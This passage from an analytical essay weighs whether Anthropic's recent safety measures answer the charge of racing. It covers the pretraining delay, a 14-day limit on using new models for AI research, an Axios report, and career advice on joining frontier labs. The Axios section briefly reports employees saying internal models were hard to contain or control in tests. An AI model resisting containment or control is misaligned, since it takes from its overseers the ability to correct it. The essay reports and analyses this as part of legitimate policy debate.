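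The new policy is especially loose about AI-assisted research. Its threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The old policy set a lower threshold, at which Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Now it commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which it says are not hard commitments.

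### Choices that cost something

The best early evidence against the charge is that Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial race. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, for the reason it had given its supporters. A company that always found a reason to go faster would have released the model. But Anthropic was then a young company with no popular product to protect, so its decision is weaker evidence of how a public company with shareholders would act.

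Amodei says that Anthropic has since given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points", but he gives no figures in the essay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice, for reasons outsiders can't easily see. Amodei's claim is plausible but hard to give much weight without a list of the decisions and what Anthropic gave up in each.

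The measures Amodei announced on 30 November are easier to judge. Anthropic delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after already moving dozens. It paused general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and limited internal use of one model pending more tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

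These losses are real, and they are awkward for both Kaplan's argument and the critics'. In February, Anthropic said that slowing down alone made little sense, but nine months later it did so. The net loss is less than six weeks because smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the delay, though Amodei says far from all of it. Investors didn't seem alarmed. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

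### The internal speed limit

The most novel measure is a limit on using AI to improve AI. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the offer absurdly small. He calculates that if it took six more generations of Claude to reach a model that nobody could stop, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

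Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI takeoff built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures depend on the takeoff model, but the mechanism is convincing. Amodei calls the wait a "first small step", which is about right. Its main value may be showing that a company can operate under such a rule.

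All of these commitments leave Anthropic in control:

| Commitment | What it binds Anthropic to do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons; publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic, which has already dropped the pause pledge |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Work toward dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy | Anthropic, which has already moved one target date |
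| Pretraining delay | Wait until at least January to start pretraining its next frontier model | Anthropic, which says it will extend the delay if progress on safety falls short |
| Release pause | Hold back new frontier models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve | Anthropic, which decides when they are good enough |
| 14-day wait | Keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for two weeks | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment and may lengthen it |

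This arrangement includes some checks. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that rivals already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the Risk Report. Each year, an outside party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic also publishes changes to the roadmap. In May it explained that it had moved the target for an ambitious security project from 15 May to 30 September to work on more pressing security improvements.

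A reviewer or an embedded evaluator can expose a broken commitment, but neither can stop Anthropic from rewriting it. The legislation Amodei proposes would change this by allowing a government agency to block a training run. His support for it is some of the better evidence of good faith, but outside enforcement remains the weakest part of Anthropic's answer to the charge until such a law passes.

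### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

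An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited the pretraining delay.

The sources are anonymous, and the report mostly treats the two companies together, so readers cannot tell how many Anthropic employees hold these views or how senior they are. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it would need to look for this kind of evidence. If alignment were turning out to be very hard, its own researchers would probably be among the first to notice. A company reasoning honestly could still disagree with them, but it would have to say what further evidence would make it stop training.

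Keeping the strongest models inside the companies, as some people in the report suggest, wouldn't answer the charge of racing. It would prevent customers from misusing those models, but a developer could still use its model to build the next one, which is the kind of acceleration METR studied. The 14-day wait and the limit on one model's internal use restrict this, but Anthropic can lift both whenever it chooses.

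## What the argument implies for a person choosing a job

An applicant decides only whether to add one person to one team, so a lab's overall effect doesn't settle whether that person should work there. A lab that does good overall may have little use for another alignment researcher, while a security engineer who would make models harder to steal may still be needed at a harmful lab.

The lab's value is still evidence about the value of working there. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, suggests assuming by default that a new employee will strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm, unless their own work clearly counteracts the company's harm. Whether it does depends mostly on the job.

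### Which jobs serve the claimed gains

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) that most jobs at a frontier company mainly help it succeed and bring powerful AI closer. It recommends avoiding those jobs unless you trust the company's leaders enough to be enthusiastic about its success. It is much more positive about jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk. The nonprofit has ties to Anthropic because Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the nonprofit's largest funder, now works there and is married to Daniela Amodei, but the advice isn't noticeably lenient toward the labs.

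Alignment research directly serves the research gain that the argument claims. It can also speed up AI development, because a model that does what customers want is more useful to them. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made models easier to control and arguably accelerated the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though experts disagree about which research does.

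The case for security work depends least on the frontier-presence argument. Once a dangerous model exists, almost everyone is better off if nobody steals it, even if the lab should never have built it. Better security can also remove one of the lab's reasons to wait, but this seems a small drawback compared with the benefit.

Policy staff try to influence governments on the lab's behalf, so the value of their work depends on what the lab asks them to do. They also help the company shape the rules for itself and its competitors. Someone who writes and enforces the lab's internal safety rules has a more direct effect on risk, at least while the company follows those rules.

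Product and sales staff bring in the money that keeps the lab at the frontier. Their work does good only if the lab does, and it adds to the commercial pressure on everyone. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that openings for people to sell and market AI products were increasing fast.

The case for taking a capabilities job depends on the whole argument being true, because capabilities work adds most directly to the acceleration that the lab's benefits have to outweigh. Training larger models probably adds more than adapting finished ones for customers. One Anthropic employee who does capabilities work believes that it reduces risk on balance, but has put the chance that this is a terrible mistake at about 25 percent. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, believes that Anthropic's part in the race makes human extinction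 more likely and would make it happen sooner. Samin urges people not to do capabilities work there, but adds, "Work on alignment at Anthropic if you must."

### What happens if you say no

To compare the options, suppose you would do 10 units of useful safety work a year at the lab, or 6 at an outside institute. If you turned the job down, the lab would hire the next candidate, who would do 7 units there. If you took it, that candidate would do 5 units elsewhere.

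| Your decision | Your work | The next candidate's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 at the lab | 5 elsewhere | 15 |
| Decline | 6 outside | 7 at the lab | 13 |

Joining gains 2 units, before subtracting any harm from strengthening the lab. Comparing only your own two jobs would give a gain of 4, but your arrival also displaces someone. If you would instead do 9 units outside the lab, declining yields a total of 16 and joining yields 15. Joining then loses 1 unit, even though you are still the best candidate for the lab's job.

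The effect of joining also depends on what the lab and the next candidate would do. If the lab would leave the post empty without you, the next candidate works elsewhere whether or not you join, so joining gains 4 in the original example. But if the next candidate would leave safety work after being turned down, joining yields only 10, which is 3 less than declining.

80,000 Hours thinks such effects are usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It argues that a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and that high salaries suggest the companies are short of talent. In a harmful job, being better than the next candidate makes things worse. 80,000 Hours is right about modeling if it means that nobody should trust exact figures, but an applicant can ask how long a post has been open and usually knows what they would do instead.

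### Why Carlsmith joined

Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in November 2025, after almost seven years spent mostly studying AI risk, to help design Claude's character and constitution at Anthropic. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, because frontier companies are well placed to do some useful things, such as publishing demonstrations of alarming behavior in their models, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. But he is wary of counting on it to do anything that would seriously damage its business. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that a fair comparison must include whatever its staff would be doing instead.

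Carlsmith puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He doesn't believe any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem. They would have to do it quickly, under intense commercial pressure, and without the chance to learn from the failures that matter most.

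He joined because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, and because he would learn more by trying it. He acknowledges an awkward objection to the role, that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from models that disobey their instructions, and a better constitution won't fix that. He replies that a model could also do great harm while obeying a badly written constitution, and that he is especially well suited to this work. He doesn't treat the question of whether Anthropic does good overall as decisive, because he knows safety-minded people who seem to do good inside institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful.

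### The objections he considered

Some people think safety-minded staff should instead work outside the labs for capability restraint, which means limiting or halting frontier development, ideally through an enforceable agreement among all developers. Companies have strong reasons to resist such limits. Carlsmith supports restraint but doesn't think everyone should work on it, because many versions only provide more time, which someone has to use to make AI safe. He adds that people inside a lab can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. That is true, but a binding halt would require a bigger sacrifice from Anthropic than almost anything else he hopes it will support, so his own warning about such sacrifices applies here.

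Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the concern that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. That concentration could encourage groupthink, make others reluctant to criticize the company and leave the field badly vulnerable if Anthropic goes wrong. He mostly accepts that he is making the problem worse. In the invented example, crowding would reduce the 10 units you could do at the lab and perhaps raise the 6 you could do at an understaffed institute.

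He agreed terms on his freedom to speak before starting. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. Informal pressure is harder to prevent through negotiation. Anthropic also once used secret non-disparagement agreements, but it has stopped using and enforcing them.

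Carlsmith also worries that working among people who believe in the company will distort his judgment. He hopes that having already published his main views will help, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree. Equity adds a financial conflict of interest, because employees who hold shares can lose money when the company puts safety first. He intends to live so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. When a reader asked why he would accept equity, he said he would take it for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and freedom, and would reconsider as his role changed. This leaves the conflict in place. Refusing the shares would make it easier for outsiders to trust his later judgments about whether a model is safe.

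His last concern is that joining will look like a full endorsement. He wrote the essay partly to prevent that, and in it he says he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. Still, many more people will hear that a well-known writer on AI risk joined Anthropic than will read his reservations.

One reader responded that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and suggested that he work for an international treaty instead. Another thought he simply weighed the same arguments differently. Most of his concessions are about the company and the state of the world, and would be just as true if he stayed away, so they can't settle whether he should join. The treaty suggestion is the stronger part of the criticism because it names an alternative. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere,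 but he chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't judge the comparison that matters most.

### Whether "better us than someone else" is enough

Another objection is that perhaps nobody has the right to help build a technology that might kill everyone, even if someone worse would otherwise build it. Philosophers would call this a deontological bar, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would have better consequences. Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?*, imagines two companies whose products have a 90 percent and an 80 percent chance of ending the world, and notes that supporting the less dangerous one can feel like endorsing evil. He cites a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being 90 percent as brutal as their coworkers.

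Alexander tentatively concludes that no such bar forbids supporting the least irresponsible lab. His best attempt at a general rule is that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others already break the norm in a way that makes you lose by keeping it. This allows Ukraine to have an army, even though a world without armies would be better. Alexander thinks the norm against supporting AI companies is already thoroughly broken because so many people work for them. But he notices that his reasoning would also permit taking the guard's job, which is a good reason to distrust it.

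*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* makes the rule depend on what the person thinks they are doing. The rule could then forbid a job only to someone who believes the company is likely to cause great harm. It would excuse an engineer who thinks the danger is imaginary, but not Carlsmith, who thinks it is real.

Carlsmith's reply addresses the related question of whether Anthropic should shut down on its own. One argument for shutting down is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by racing but all would be better off if none did, so Anthropic should act as it wants every developer to act. He answers that some developers intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint wouldn't lead them to hold back. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that stopping would end the race, but a weaker one to people who object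 to a company risking their lives without their consent. Carlsmith himself says that no private company should be in a position to do that.

The objection is much stronger against some jobs than others. Someone who trains larger models adds to the danger directly, much as a camp guard carries out the brutality. But a security engineer mostly reduces the danger, and it would be odd to say that this wrongs the public. The engineer may still make the company look more respectable than it deserves, which is a real drawback but different from imposing a grave risk. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case for refusing work you believe would itself be harmful, even when someone else would do it.

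### Pressing from inside or leaving

Someone already at a lab faces a different choice, because they have some influence to use or give up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after about three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His account fairly describes how the frontier-presence argument can turn into an argument for speed.

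Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of how the race looks to someone inside it, not of any particular misconduct.

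Coxon's resignation still had an effect that an internal memo couldn't have had. His announcement had more than 115 million views by the time of the interview, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention, so nobody can say how much of it was due to him.

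Two people who stayed also made his warning more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that senior employees at AI developers tend to be more worried than junior ones. Their posts show that at least some senior staff can speak bluntly in public and keep their jobs, but are weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior employee who criticized a particular product or decision.

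The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* is a weaker example of pressure from inside than its long list of signatures suggests. Amodei and at least four of Anthropic's other co-founders signed it, so employees who signed weren't defying their bosses. The letter also asked the US government for help and didn't commit any company to slowing down. It was mainly valuable for showing that people across rival companies shared the same concern. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it for roughly that reason and said he would also like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

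Staff have sometimes won more from their own employer. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer page with some advice for people already at frontier companies, says that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained "meaningful clarifications and commitments". It also warns that such employees' influence "may disappear soon". This warning seems plausible because staff will have less bargaining power as AI does more of the labs' research.

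Leaving does the most good when the person has something better to do or something specific to say. Jade Leung went from leading governance work at OpenAI to being chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, where she uses the same expertise for a government. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril" but not specifying why he was leaving. His warning gave outsiders little to act on. When several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, citing a lack of support, the company dissolved their team. Resigning from a safety job can leave the most needed work undone, whereas Coxon, by leaving, at least stopped helping to train stronger models.

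### Questions to settle before accepting

A candidate can't calculate the lab's effect on the world, but can answer some narrower questions.

- Which role would you actually have? Find out what the team did last quarter and who decides its priorities. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try out for other roles, and advises employees to act if their job changes in a way that defeats their reason for taking it.
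- What would you do instead? Compare the offer with a specific job, perhaps at a government institute or an independent evaluator. Governments can't match the labs' pay and so find it harder to recruit, which may make you more valuable there.
- What would make you quit? Write it down before you start, and give a copy to someone whose income doesn't depend on the company. Choose events that you would be able to observe, such as a move to capabilities work or a release that your own team considers unsafe. A company can rewrite its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, so your conditions shouldn't depend on its policy staying the same.
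- Could you afford to? Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI. Work out how long you could live without the salary, and whether you would really walk away from unvested shares. If the answer is no, the conditions you wrote down won't protect you.
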